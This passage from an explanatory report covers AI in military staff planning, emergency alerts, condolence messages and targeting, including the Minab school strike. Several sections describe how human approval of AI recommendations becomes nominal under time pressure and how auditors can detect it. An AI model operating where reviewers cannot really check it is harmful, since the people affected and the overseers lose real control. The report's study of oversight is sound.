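In the other exercise, Army strategists in training developed American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the AI's first one. Neither the students nor the AI mentioned Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought a serious omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason abductively, by which they mean making decisions when faced with the unknown. They argue that it can only extend patterns from its training data, so it will fail when something new happens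 in war.

The exercise doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Taiwan is one of the most familiar subjects in writing about China and the United States, so the AI missed something well known, not something unprecedented. The students, who can presumably reason abductively, missed it too. Wilcox and Metcalf say that no amount of prompting can produce unforeseen insights from a limited model, but they don't report asking the AI which regional interests the proposal had left out. They describe their evidence as "anecdotal and experiential".

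GPT-4o is also well behind current models. The recent success of AI forecasters suggests that models can do more than repeat the past, although an enemy's new tactic, unlike a forecasting tournament question, doesn't come with a list of possible answers.

Wilcox and Metcalf also cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who found no meaningful pattern in command decisions since the Korean War. Kahneman and Klein found that people need a regular environment to develop reliable intuition, so if there is no pattern, commanders will struggle too. The War College could test the claim directly by writing new scenarios, leaving an important factor out of each, and asking officers and a current model separately what is missing.

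### How large should the staff be?

If two students with AI can do much of the work of 14, headquarters could perhaps be far smaller, as the War on the Rocks essay argues. A smaller staff needs less equipment, moves more easily and gives off fewer radio signals for the enemy to find, which matters when drones are searching for command posts. The essay proposes the deepest cuts among the people who collect data and assemble briefings, while largely keeping those who coordinate the work, challenge it and are accountable for it.

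Wilcox and Metcalf think it is too early to reorganise staffs around AI agents. Earlier War College experiments found that language models could not reliably calculate, reason about geography or retain information over long exchanges. Better models and links to other software may remove these weaknesses. Thunderforge, for example, leaves the calculations to established simulations. Their other objection would still apply. Wilcox and Metcalf want the officer who briefs a plan to understand it well enough to take responsibility for it, and to stop using AI when that understanding declines.

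The Staff College experiment measured the briefs but not how well the two teams understood them. The 14 students had each worked through part of the problem and could probably have explained why the staff rejected an assumption. Two people who spent an hour generating products may know the plan less well. Two people also can't run a headquarters day and night, and would lose half their staff if one of them were killed.

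The essay acknowledges the danger of cutting too far. Officers may trust polished plans they cannot easily check, and may be unable to plan when the network fails. An enemy could also exploit their trust by setting out decoys and sending false signals, without touching the software. The essay doesn't resolve where its experts will come from, which is Bainbridge's problem of the second generation of operators. An officer who notices that an infrared weapon won't work through cloud has probably built many such plans by hand, often in the junior jobs the essay proposes cutting first.

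Some commands are adding agents before deciding on staff numbers. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the command has mapped out an entire cyber protection team of AI agents. Its commander says the agents will strengthen the workforce, not replace it, and that people still check all the agents' work. Harvard's Belfer Center has published a call for the Pentagon to experiment aggressively with agents in joint planning, and the War on the Rocks essay proposes a pilot at one headquarters.

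Such a pilot should compare a full staff without AI, a full staff with AI and a smaller staff with AI on the same missions. Each staff should also plan once with false intelligence and once with the network down. If the smaller staff can't produce a workable plan by hand before the battalions need it, the Army has cut too many people, even if that staff's plans were good while the system worked.

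## Writing and sending crisis messages with AI

Crisis communication is what authorities and organisations tell the public before, during and after an emergency, from advice on packing a bag to the notice that it is safe to go home. Trained officers who receive a brigade's order can call back and ask what it means, but a public warning goes to thousands of strangers at once, some of whom are asleep, driving or unable to read the language it is in. A language model can draft any of these messages in seconds, but people still have to establish the facts, decide whether to warn and notice when the public has misunderstood.

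SAPEA, a group of European science academies, reviewed the evidence for the European Commission in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025). It concluded that AI does well at standardised, data-heavy tasks that recur in floods, wildfires and droughts, but badly when a situation is new, depends on local context or forces a choice between values. The working group had less than six months and set out principles instead of rating products, so a town can't use the review to pick a tool. But the distinction between these two kinds of work is useful because sending a warning involves both.

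### What a warning has to contain

The standard account of how people respond to warnings comes from *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (1990), in which the disaster researchers Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen drew on decades of studies. People have to understand a warning, believe it, accept that it applies to them and decide what to do before they act. Most also look for confirmation first by ringing a neighbour, looking out of the window or searching for news, which researchers call milling. Each fact missing from the warning gives them another reason to do this.

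In *Effective Alerts and Warnings*, her written testimony to the US Congress, Sutton (2025) lists five things that every warning needs: the source, the hazard and its effects, the place, the time, and the action people should take. Only 8.5 per cent of the wireless alerts that American authorities sent to phones between 2012 and 2022 had all five. Alerts used to be limited to 90 characters, and many authorities still keep to that limit although phones now accept 360. They also use jargon. In one of Sutton's studies, many people couldn't tell that an "evacuation warning" means get ready and an "evacuation order" means leave now.

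Sutton and her colleagues have turned the five elements into a template with standard wording for 48 hazards. *Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Sutton, 2025) describes a test with 973 New Yorkers, who each read an alert about one of five hazards, including a chemical release. Compared with alerts in the usual style, the template improved people's understanding, their belief that the hazard was real and their confidence that they could protect themselves. It did not change whether they thought the danger applied to them or how well they could decide what to do. The template also did better in a replication with 1,676 people in five other cities.

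### Gathering reports and deciding whether to warn

Suppose ammonia starts leaking from a cold-storage warehouse. Within minutes the fire service has dozens of calls, a radio message from the first crew and many social media posts. AI can transcribe the calls, translate them, group them by location and pick out those that mention breathing trouble. But an officer should decide which reports count as confirmed, since ten posts about an explosion may all repeat one rumour.

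AI systems can also misinterpret their source material. Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *AI-generated alerts in Colorado apps reported inaccurate fire and shooting incidents* (2026) describes apps that use AI to summarise emergency radio traffic. In January, one told residents of Frederick that firefighters were fighting a commercial fire downtown, but the crews were on a training exercise. Chatbots can also invent events. When SCEC, a Californian earthquake research centre, asked several chatbots about a supposed recent earthquake in Malibu, one described a magnitude 6.8 earthquake that had never happened, while another replied that it didn't have enough information.

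According to SAPEA, the EU's AI Act treats systems that classify emergency calls or prioritise the dispatch of crews as high-risk, but does not list general early-warning tools as such unless they directly affect dispatch. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

The next decision is whether to send a warning. AI can estimate how far the gas will drift and how many people live in its path, and compare these estimates with a threshold that officials set in advance, as in the flood example. Earthquake systems send alerts without human approval because the shaking arrives within seconds, but a gas leak usually leaves a few minutes for someone to weigh the risk of a false alarm against the risk of staying silent.

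Late warnings and needless alerts both harm people. During the Eaton Fire in January 2025, residents of western Altadena, near Los Angeles, got no evacuation order until about 3:25 in the morning, some nine hours after the fire started. Needless alerts cause harm later, when people switch alerts off. A national survey by the research organisation RAND found the highest opt-out rate in Texas, which, Sutton notes, also sends the most alerts about abducted children and routinely sends them statewide. The survey doesn't prove that the alerts caused people to opt out. If they did, someone who turned off alerts after a midnight message in Texas could miss a warning while visiting another state.

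### Choosing the area and the action

A computer model can map the likely path of the ammonia within a minute. It can also set out what would happen if people stayed indoors or left. The fire commander should decide which area to warn and whether to tell people there to stay or leave. Leaving protects people only if they don't drive through the gas, and the commander may know that a level crossing on the main road out is closed. A mistake could make the warning area too large or too small, or send people towards the danger.

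An alert can go far beyond its intended area even when no AI is involved. On 9 January 2025, Los Angeles County meant to warn people near the Kenneth Fire, on its western edge, to prepare to leave. The alert went to nearly ten million people across the county, who read that there was an evacuation warning "in your area". A correction followed about 20 minutes later. *Sounding the Alarm* (2025), a report from the office of Congressman Robert Garcia, found that staff had drawn the right area, but the alerting software had failed to pass it on to the federal system that distributes alerts.

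A second person checking the map would not have caught this error, because the map was right. The check has to use what the federal system has received. If that system had shown that the alert was about to reach ten million people, anyone expecting a few thousand would have stopped it. The software could also block any alert with no area attached. If the message had named the fire and the nearest towns, people forty miles away would have known at once that it was not for them, though they would still have received it.

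### Drafting the alert

The officer in Riverton now asks a language model for an alert. Here is an invented draft with the kinds of fault that matter most:

> URGENT: Authorities are responding to an anhydrous ammonia (NH3) release in the Mill Road area. Residents should shelter in place or evacuate if necessary. Remain calm and avoid the area. Crews expect to contain the leak by 9 PM. Monitor official channels for updates.

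It reads smoothly and is nearly useless. "Authorities" could be anyone. "Anhydrous ammonia (NH3) release" means little to most people, and nothing in the draft explains what the gas does. The "Mill Road area" has no edges. Readers must choose between staying and leaving, which is the decision they most need someone to make for them. Nobody told the model that crews would contain the leak by nine, and a family that believes it may open the windows at five past. The corrected alert is:

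> Riverton Fire Department: AMMONIA GAS LEAK at Harlow Cold Storage, 400 Mill Road, since 7:40 PM. Breathing the gas can burn your lungs or kill. If you are between Mill Road, Canal Street, Route 9 and the river, GO INSIDE NOW. Close doors and windows. Turn off fans, heating and air conditioning. Stay inside until we send an all-clear. Updates: radio 98.1 FM

This has all five elements and, at 358 characters, just fits a US wireless alert. A good model with the template in its instructions would probably avoid the jargon and name the source. But it can't fill in the boundary, or whether people should shelter or leave, until the commander has decided. Its instructions should tell it to leave those details blank until then, because filling them with something plausible is more dangerous.

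The template also works without AI. Sutton's team built free software that takes officials through it step by step, and trained more than 500 American emergency managers to use it. An organisation considering buying an AI drafting tool should therefore compare it with a fill-in form, which can't invent a time of containment, rather than with an official writing from scratch.

AI has a clearer advantage when one alert needs several versions. PreventionWeb describes staff in a disaster writing 90-character alerts, 360-character alerts, broadcast messages and social media posts, where a small formatting error can do harm. Guidehouse's *Harnessing AI with emergency alerts and warnings*, a consultancy's account of its own work for St. Mary's County, describes a model that had to keep to each character limit and flag any hazard unusual for the county for confirmation. That check might catch a typing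 error, but it could also delay the warning about a rare event, which people have the least experience of handling.

### How well does AI write warnings?

In *CrisiText*, Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for training models to write crisis messages. They took cases from archived American alerts and a database of terrorist attacks, and used GPT-4o-mini to turn each case into a sequence of events. The model then wrote a warning for each event, following published advice on tone and official safety instructions. The dataset contains more than 100,000 warnings covering 13 kinds of emergency, plus three deliberately flawed versions of each warning. Two experts in crisis communication reviewed 1,000 of the warnings without deliberate flaws. They found wrong advice in 5 and made small edits to another 38. Given the sample size, the true rate of wrong advice could be anywhere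 from about 0.2 to 1.2 per cent.

The researchers then trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the dataset and compared its warnings with those GPT-4o-mini had written for the same events. ROUGE-1 measures how many words two texts share, and BERTScore measures how close they are in meaning.

| How the model wrote | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with guidelines and two examples | 0.305 | 0.675 |
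| Trained on the dataset | 0.435 | 0.757 |
| Trained, and also given safety instructions and earlier messages | 0.453 | 0.774 |

Training helped the model imitate the reference warnings, but the references have faults too. GPT-4o-mini had instructions to avoid words that might cause panic, such as "terrorist" and "dangerous", and not to name the weapon in an attack. After a bomb attack on a tax office in Aix-en-Provence, the best-scoring system told people only that "an incident has taken place", which leaves out the hazard, one of Sutton's five elements. The wording also conflicts with expert advice, co-written by Sutton and used by Gonella and colleagues, that words conveying seriousness make people feel more urgency. In a heat warning for six named counties, the same system wrote "in your area", as Los Angeles County had done.

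In one setup, the untrained model also added places that were not in the events it was given. It put the Aix bombing on a particular street and headed the heat warning with two cities. Its messages in that setup averaged 391 characters, too long for a wireless alert. When it had examples to follow, it often warned about an earlier event instead of the latest one. These were small models from 2024, and current ones would probably keep to the format far better. Gonella and colleagues acknowledge that they did little to test factual accuracy, and they want such tools to assist experts, not replace them.

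Their most promising result for augmentation came from training the model to correct flawed warnings rather than write them. An AI judge preferred the corrected version on tone in 94 per cent of comparisons and on instructions in 85 per cent. If that holds for warnings written by people, an official could write the alert and have the AI look for what is missing.

### Translating and checking

American phone alerts can appear in English and Spanish, but a town may need several other languages. AI can translate the ammonia alert into all of them at once, but a fluent speaker should decide whether the instruction still means the same thing. A literal translation of "shelter in place" may read as an instruction to go to a shelter, which would send people out into the gas. The translation may also be too long, as a 358-character English alert is unlikely to fit in Spanish. Ideally, fluent speakers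 should approve a template in each language before any leak, so that only the place and time need to be changed when one happens.

For the final check, someone should compare the alert's address, four boundaries, time and action with the incident log, because checking only the wording won't catch a wrong street. AI can mark any statement that has no match in the log, and would have flagged "by 9 PM" in the faulty draft. It can't tell whether the log is wrong, so the checker should confirm the action with the commander by radio.

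### Sending

Software can deliver an alert to every channel, but a named person should authorise it. At 8:07 am on 13 January 2018, an officer at Hawaii's emergency management agency sent phones across the state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile, which included the words "this is not a drill". According to the Federal Communications Commission's 2018 report, a supervisor had started an unannounced exercise at the change of shift. The recorded message used in the exercise began and ended with a statement that it was an exercise, but it also contained the phrase "this is not a drill". The officer believed the attack was real, chose the live alert and clicked to confirm.

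The confirmation screen was useless as a check because the officer only had to confirm a decision he had already made. Requiring a second officer's approval would very probably have stopped him, since others on duty had recognised the exercise. A call to the military command that was supposed to have detected the missile would also have stopped him. Eight years later, the Colorado app also treated an exercise as real, so neither a person nor a machine should judge alone whether a radio message is an exercise.

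The agency's rules did not require a second person, and American alerting requirements remain minimal. Sutton told Congress that only one person in each authority has to complete the two-hour online course, even if several people can send alerts. The monthly proficiency test covers the software, and a message reading "Test, Test, Test" is enough to pass.

### Watching the response and answering people

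Once the alert is out, AI can sort thousands of posts and calls and show officials what people have misunderstood. If a hundred residents of Riverton ask whether they should drive away, the alert's instruction is unclear. Officials should decide whether to reword the alert or only answer the question. They should also remember that people without power or a signal are missing from the data.

They also have to watch for fakes. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) describes the tsunami alerts around the Pacific in July 2025. Within minutes, social media filled with AI-generated videos of giant waves, and many got millions of views before moderators or fact-checkers could respond. Someone trying to confirm a real warning may now find a convincing video of a disaster that hasn't happened.

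AI could also reply to people directly, which no emergency service has the staff to do for every post. Song, Anik and colleagues, in *Dynamic Fusion of Large Language Models for Crisis Communication*, presented at the ISCRAM conference on crisis information systems in 2025, tested this on Twitter posts from Hurricane Irma in 2017. They had three small models write replies in three ways: from instructions alone, with extracts from two federal guides to disaster assistance, and by combining the first two replies into a third. They then calculated an overall score:

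Overall = 0.4 × professionalism + 0.4 × actionability + 0.1 × empathy + 0.1 × relevance

| Model | Instructions only | With federal guides | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Mistral | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Qwen | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

The combined replies scored highest for every model, though for Qwen the gain over simple instructions was only 0.01. The method had an advantage, because the model that combined the replies received their scores on the same four measures used to evaluate the result. The weighting also meant that the combined replies' empathy scores, between 0.04 and 0.08, hardly affected their totals.

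An AI also judged professionalism and actionability, and it agreed well with human raters on a sample of 100. But a reply earned full marks for professionalism by naming specific organisations and giving contact details, and the study reports no separate test of whether those details were correct. A reply could score very well while sending a family to a shelter that filled up an hour ago. The federal guides explain how to claim assistance, but the system would need a live list to know which shelters have room tonight. A person should take over when someone reports an injury or says they are trapped.

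### Correcting and closing the alert

Hawaii took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones, partly because it had no message ready for a false alarm. AI could draft a correction alongside every alert, so officials would only have to approve it. A person must decide when the danger is over. In Riverton, that means waiting for gas readings from the streets as well as a report that the valve is closed.

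*Are we safe yet?* (Walpole, Sutton and Olson, 2025) notes that authorities rarely send any message after an alert. When they do, the message often gives the status of the alert ("cancelled", "expired") and leaves people to guess whether the hazard has gone. In an experiment with 815 residents of Portland, Oregon, people who got a complete closing message were better able to decide what to do, felt less need to look for more information, and thought better of the organisation that sent it. For the ammonia leak, "The gas has cleared. You may go outside" would be better than "shelter order lifted", because it tells people that the hazard has gone and what they can do.

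### Good scores and what people do

Studies of these messages measure at least three different things. The CrisiText scores show how closely one text resembles another, and the ISCRAM scores show how fully a reply has the features its designers wanted. Sutton's experiments show what people thought after reading an alert when they were not in danger. That is closer to what matters, but even on this measure the template did not help people decide what to do. None of the three observed whether people took protective action, such as going indoors.

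The lack of evidence extends beyond these studies. Shams, a doctoral student, reviewed 27 works in *Can AI Replace Human Stakeholders in Emergency Management?* and found that most of the research on AI in emergency management was conceptual or relied on simulations and demonstrations. SAPEA also found no evidence yet on how much human control suits each use of AI in a crisis. There is currently very little evidence on whether AI-written warnings save lives or lead to deaths.

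A town could start to fill the gap by testing lower-stakes messages, such as boil-water notices. It could send an official's version to some randomly chosen districts and an AI-assisted version to the others, once someone has checked that both are complete and correct. A short survey the next day would show how many households boiled their water and how soon they started. For evacuations, the town could use traffic counts and shelter registers to compare what people did before and after it adopted AI assistance. Differences between fires would make this comparison less reliable, but it would be better than nothing.

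### When people blame the organisation

The warehouse company in Riverton also has to speak to the public, and people will judge it. In his situational crisis communication theory, the American researcher Timothy Coombs advises organisations to match their response to how far people hold them responsible. An organisation should first tell people how to protect themselves, then help them cope by expressing concern and explaining what it is doing. It should attend to its reputation only after that.

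| Cause of the leak | Coombs's category | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder opened a valve | Victim | Safety information and sympathy are usually enough |
| A well-maintained valve failed | Accident | Explain that the company did not intend the leak or could not control its cause |
| Managers had skipped inspections | Preventable | Apologise and compensate |

A history of similar leaks makes people blame the company more, so it should respond to an accident as it would to a preventable crisis. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Ma and Zhan found that organisations suffer badly when people hold them responsible, but that matching the response to the crisis helps only modestly. The theory therefore predicts people's anger better than it helps companies reduce it.

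AI can draft all three responses in advance, but the company has to decide what it knows about the cause and what it accepts responsibility for. The typical error is a phrase that unintentionally commits the company to an answer. If a model writes that the leak followed "an unforeseen equipment failure", the company has adopted the explanation in the middle row of the table before anyone has inspected the valve. If investigators later find the skipped inspections, the first statement will look like a lie.

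### Condolences and apologies from a machine

In February 2023, a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University. Three days later, an office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College, in Tennessee, emailed students about looking after one another. A line at the bottom credited the text to ChatGPT. Students were offended, the college apologised, and two administrators stepped back from their duties in that office while the university investigated.

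Vanderbilt bore no responsibility for the shooting, so according to Coombs's theory, expressing sympathy and offering support would have been enough. By sending the email, the college created a second, preventable crisis. The college had not put the message through its usual rounds of review. The message also referred to "shootings" when there had been only one, and most of it could have been written after any tragedy. A reviewer who looked for sentences specific to the college would probably have stopped it, whether or not they knew about ChatGPT.

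Experiments suggest that much of the harm came from the line crediting AI. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) had people describe a difficult situation and then read a reply. AI-written replies made them feel more heard than replies written by people, but the same reply made them feel less heard if they believed it came from an AI. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin and colleagues (2025) also found, across nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, that people rated AI-written replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them.

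AI help seems to weaken apologies too. Glikson and Asscher (2023), in *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context*, found that people thought a colleague's apology less authentic, and were less willing to forgive, when AI had helped with it. People may be reacting more to a perceived lack of effort than to the technology. Liu, Kang and Wei, in *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance*, asked 208 adults to imagine that a friend had used AI to help write a supportive message. Participants thought the friend had made less effort and were less satisfied with the friendship, but they reacted similarly when the friend had got help from another person.

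These studies complicate SAPEA's view that building trust takes emotional intelligence that AI systems cannot replicate. AI can produce words that comfort people, but it can't give them the knowledge that someone took the trouble to write those words, which may be most of a condolence's value. None of the experiments tested a public institution writing to a community after a killing, where people may expect less personal effort from the sender or may resent its absence more.

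Hiding the AI's role would avoid the penalty only until someone found out. In Rubin and colleagues' studies, people who merely suspected that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply found it less supportive. A dean who wants to console students should write the three or four sentences herself, then ask the AI to check the facts and whether she has included the counselling service's number. The fire department doesn't have this problem with its ammonia alert, because people sealing their windows don't care who wrote it.

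## Keeping human approval real when time is short

Requiring a person to approve each alert would not have stopped Hawaii's false missile warning, because a person did approve it. Approval is nominal when a person formally makes the decision but lacks the time, the information or the power to decide otherwise. When approval of an AI's recommendations is nominal, the AI is in effect making the decision, even if the system is formally described as augmentation.

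### How approval becomes a formality

Organisations seldom decide to replace a reviewer's judgement and keep her approval in name only. This can happen because they buy faster software without hiring more reviewers. Suppose an officer reviews an AI system's recommendations for an eight-hour shift. If there are 48, she has ten minutes for each and can open the sources or phone somebody. If a faster system produces 480, she has one minute for each, and if the next version produces 2,400, she has 12 seconds. The rule still requires her approval, so the system is still at level five on the scale of Parasuraman and colleagues. But she can't read a file in 12 seconds, so she approves almost everything.

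Other pressures also encourage approval. Approving usually takes one click, while rejecting may require a written reason or a call to a superior. Managers can see a backlog but not a mistaken approval. Automation bias also grows as the recommendations keep proving correct.

Human approval can become a formality in civilian work too. The news organisation ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that doctors at the American health insurer had signed more than 300,000 denials in two months, after software flagged the claims. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up payment for routine tests. Whatever the purpose, a signature given in 1.2 seconds only records who is formally responsible.

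### Signs an auditor can check

An auditor should start by timing how long a competent person needs to open and read the evidence, then count the approvals that took less time. If reading takes three minutes and half the approvals took under 20 seconds, half the cases had no review. The average time per case can mislead, because a few long reviews can hide hundreds of very short ones.

The auditor should then check whether reviewers could open the underlying evidence and whether they did. A reviewer who sees only the AI's summary may notice contradictions in it, but she can't tell that it relies on a ten-year-old photograph.

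It is harder to tell from a log whether a reviewer has the power to refuse. The auditor can ask whether she may reject a recommendation without permission, whether anyone has suffered for doing so, and what happens if she doesn't respond. If the action goes ahead when her time runs out, the system is at level six, even if the manual uses a different term.

Finally, a reviewer should reject some recommendations. Suppose 5 per cent of an AI's recommendations are wrong, and a reviewer catches 60 per cent of those and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the good ones. She will reject about five in every hundred. At those rates, the chance of no rejections in a hundred cases is below 1 per cent, so a record with none would be strong evidence that she isn't reviewing. If the system erred only once in a thousand cases, the same record would be much weaker evidence. The auditor also has to know whether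 the rejections were right, as the example of the three district offices showed.

### What a review is worth

The same reviewer can be used to work out whether review is worth having at all. Suppose that every error costs 100, whether it is bad advice that goes through or good advice that she blocks. Per case:

- Catching wrong recommendations saves 0.05 × 0.60 × 100 = 3.0.
- Rejecting good ones costs 0.95 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.9.

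Review therefore gains 1.1 per case, before counting any losses from delay. If haste halves her catch rate to 30 per cent, she saves only 1.5 and still loses 1.9, so review does more harm than good. She has to catch at least 38 per cent of the wrong recommendations for review to break even.

The result depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious each kind of error is. In the last row of the table, the penalty for wrongly rejecting a recommendation is only 10, as it might be if an army could check a target again and attack it the next day.

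| Situation | Catches 60% | Catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% wrong, every error costs 100 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| 2% wrong, every error costs 100 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| 5% wrong, a wrong rejection costs 10 | +2.8 | +1.3 |

As in the hydrologist's case, a review that helps with one AI can do harm with a more accurate one. When a wrong action is far worse than a missed opportunity, even a hurried review is worthwhile unless the delay does great harm. But all of these figures apply only if the reviewer can detect the mistake. If she sees the same faulty record as the AI, her catch rate for that mistake is zero, however long she looks.

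### AI-supported targeting in the Iran war

The American air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites officials who said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Maven, made by Palantir, combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes officers planning strikes in Maven by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

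Accounts differ on the role of the language model inside Maven. The Decoder cites reports that Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, which carries a New York Times report, describes a smaller role in which Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said that people kept the final say over what to attack and when.

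American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target, since many people could work at once and some may have prepared targets beforehand. The Pentagon has not published the logs, which are the only way to find out how long each review took and what the reviewer opened.

### The strike on the school in Minab

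On that first day, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that more than 150 people were killed, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

In March, a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States at fault and pointed to outdated targeting data, as The New York Times first reported. The Washington Post (2026) confirmed with its own sources that the inquiry appeared to attribute the strike to the US military. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* recounts that walls, separate entrances and a playground had been visible in satellite images for years.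 An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which kept listing the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

Most of this comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon has not released its findings. Investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, and an official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and involved several layers of the process. In October, The Straits Times' sources said senior officials intended to withhold the report until at least after the November elections. Bills in both houses of Congress would force its release.

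A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd. Its report is not binding.

### Was AI to blame?

No published account establishes that an AI system chose the school by itself. Officials have given conflicting explanations. Those who spoke to the New York Times in March thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Semafor's sources blamed people, though Semafor also reported that reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the old record unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones.

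Bloomberg's later investigation attributed a larger role to AI. According to Hindustan Times' summary, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They also blamed cuts in civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

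By contrast, sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

If Bloomberg's sources are right, staff assumed the record was sound because Maven raised no warning, which is an error of omission. If CNN's are right, a warning appeared and somebody decided not to spend time on it. Both could be true of different people or different software. The first failure calls for software that checks the age of its sources, while the second calls for a rule that no strike goes ahead until a named person has resolved the warning. In either case people failed to check, possibly because the software let their commanders demand more targets than staff could check, so "humans, not AI"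 is too simple an answer.

### Was there really no time?

According to The Intercept (2026), proper verification means corroborating a target with other intelligence and examining it, and the civilians around it, as close to real time as possible. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare old and new photographs of a site, checking 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, or one twelve-hour shift for 42 analysts. Sites like the school at Minab don't move, so analysts could do most of this work before the war for those already in a database, leaving only a last check for civilians on the day. The shortage of time at Minab therefore seems to have been largely the military's own doing.

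AI could also do some of the checking. After the attack came to light, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers might have missed, according to a source cited by Bloomberg. A military can use the time AI saves for more targets or for better checks, and commanders make that choice before anyone approves an individual target.

There is little evidence on whether AI-supported targeting protects civilians overall. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), a newsletter critical of Palantir's work, cites figures from the monitoring group Airwars on American strikes in Somalia. Airwars documented 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017, and 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after. Civilian deaths per strike rose from about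 0.4 to 0.5, but the military also loosened its targeting rules in those years and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, so the effect of AI can't be isolated from these figures.

### What witnesses told Congress

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's congressional hearing on 16 September, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), discussed nominal approval. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, as quoted in Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She doubted that one person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm. She said AI has shortened some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

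Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA argued that at such speeds it is hard to tell whether anyone exercised real discernment before a strike. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate focused too much on how autonomous a system is. He wanted policymakers to ask how the system fails in a particular setting and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. Small changes to a statistical system's inputs can produce very different outputs, so an officer used to ordinary software may not expect its mistakes.

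The witnesses included three from advocacy groups or think tanks with established positions on military AI, and they presented arguments rather than measurements of how officers review targets. But findings by the Pentagon's inspector general support their point about audits. In May, he reported that the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its data platform, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Without that data, as Klasing also pointed out, the military has limited means of finding out whether AI contributes to strikes on civilians.

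### Earthquake alerts that nobody approves

Sometimes there is no time for human approval. ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's earthquake warning system for the American West Coast, detects the first, weaker waves of an earthquake and warns people before the stronger, damaging ones arrive. These travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so they take about 20 seconds to reach a town 70 kilometres away. If the system needs eight seconds to detect the earthquake and reach people's phones, people in the town have 12 seconds to get under a table. If an official took 15 seconds to approve the alert, it would arrive after the shaking had started.

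ShakeAlert is therefore a clear case of substitution, but people still use judgement to set its rules. Government phone alerts go out when the estimated magnitude is at least 5 and the expected shaking at the phone's location passes a set intensity. In July 2019, a Los Angeles app that used ShakeAlert sent no alert for two strong earthquakes near Ridgecrest, because the expected shaking in the city was below its threshold. Many residents had felt the shaking and wanted a warning, so officials lowered the threshold.

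The system also gives false alerts. On 4 December 2025, it reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened, and phones in Nevada and California sounded alarms. The Geological Survey cancelled the report. In October 2023, a person caused a different kind of false alarm by mixing up time zones, so the MyShake app sent a drill at 3:19 a.m. instead of 10:19 a.m.

Requiring a seismologist to approve every alert might have stopped the false one in Nevada, but the delay would have made most real alerts useless. Changing the rule for sending alerts is better, for instance by requiring more stations to detect the shaking first. That would delay real warnings by a second or two, so someone still has to decide how many false alarms the change must prevent to justify the delay.

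Substitution is acceptable for earthquake warnings because a false alert usually just frightens people and sends them under a table for a minute, and engineers can test each rule against thousands of past earthquakes. A missile-defence crew may have as little time, but a mistake can kill the crew of a friendly aircraft, as the Patriot incidents showed. If nobody can approve each shot, people have to decide in advance where the system may fire, at what, and when someone must switch it off. Lack of time does not justify skipping human approval for a strike on a building that has stood in the same place for years.

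### Who takes the blame?

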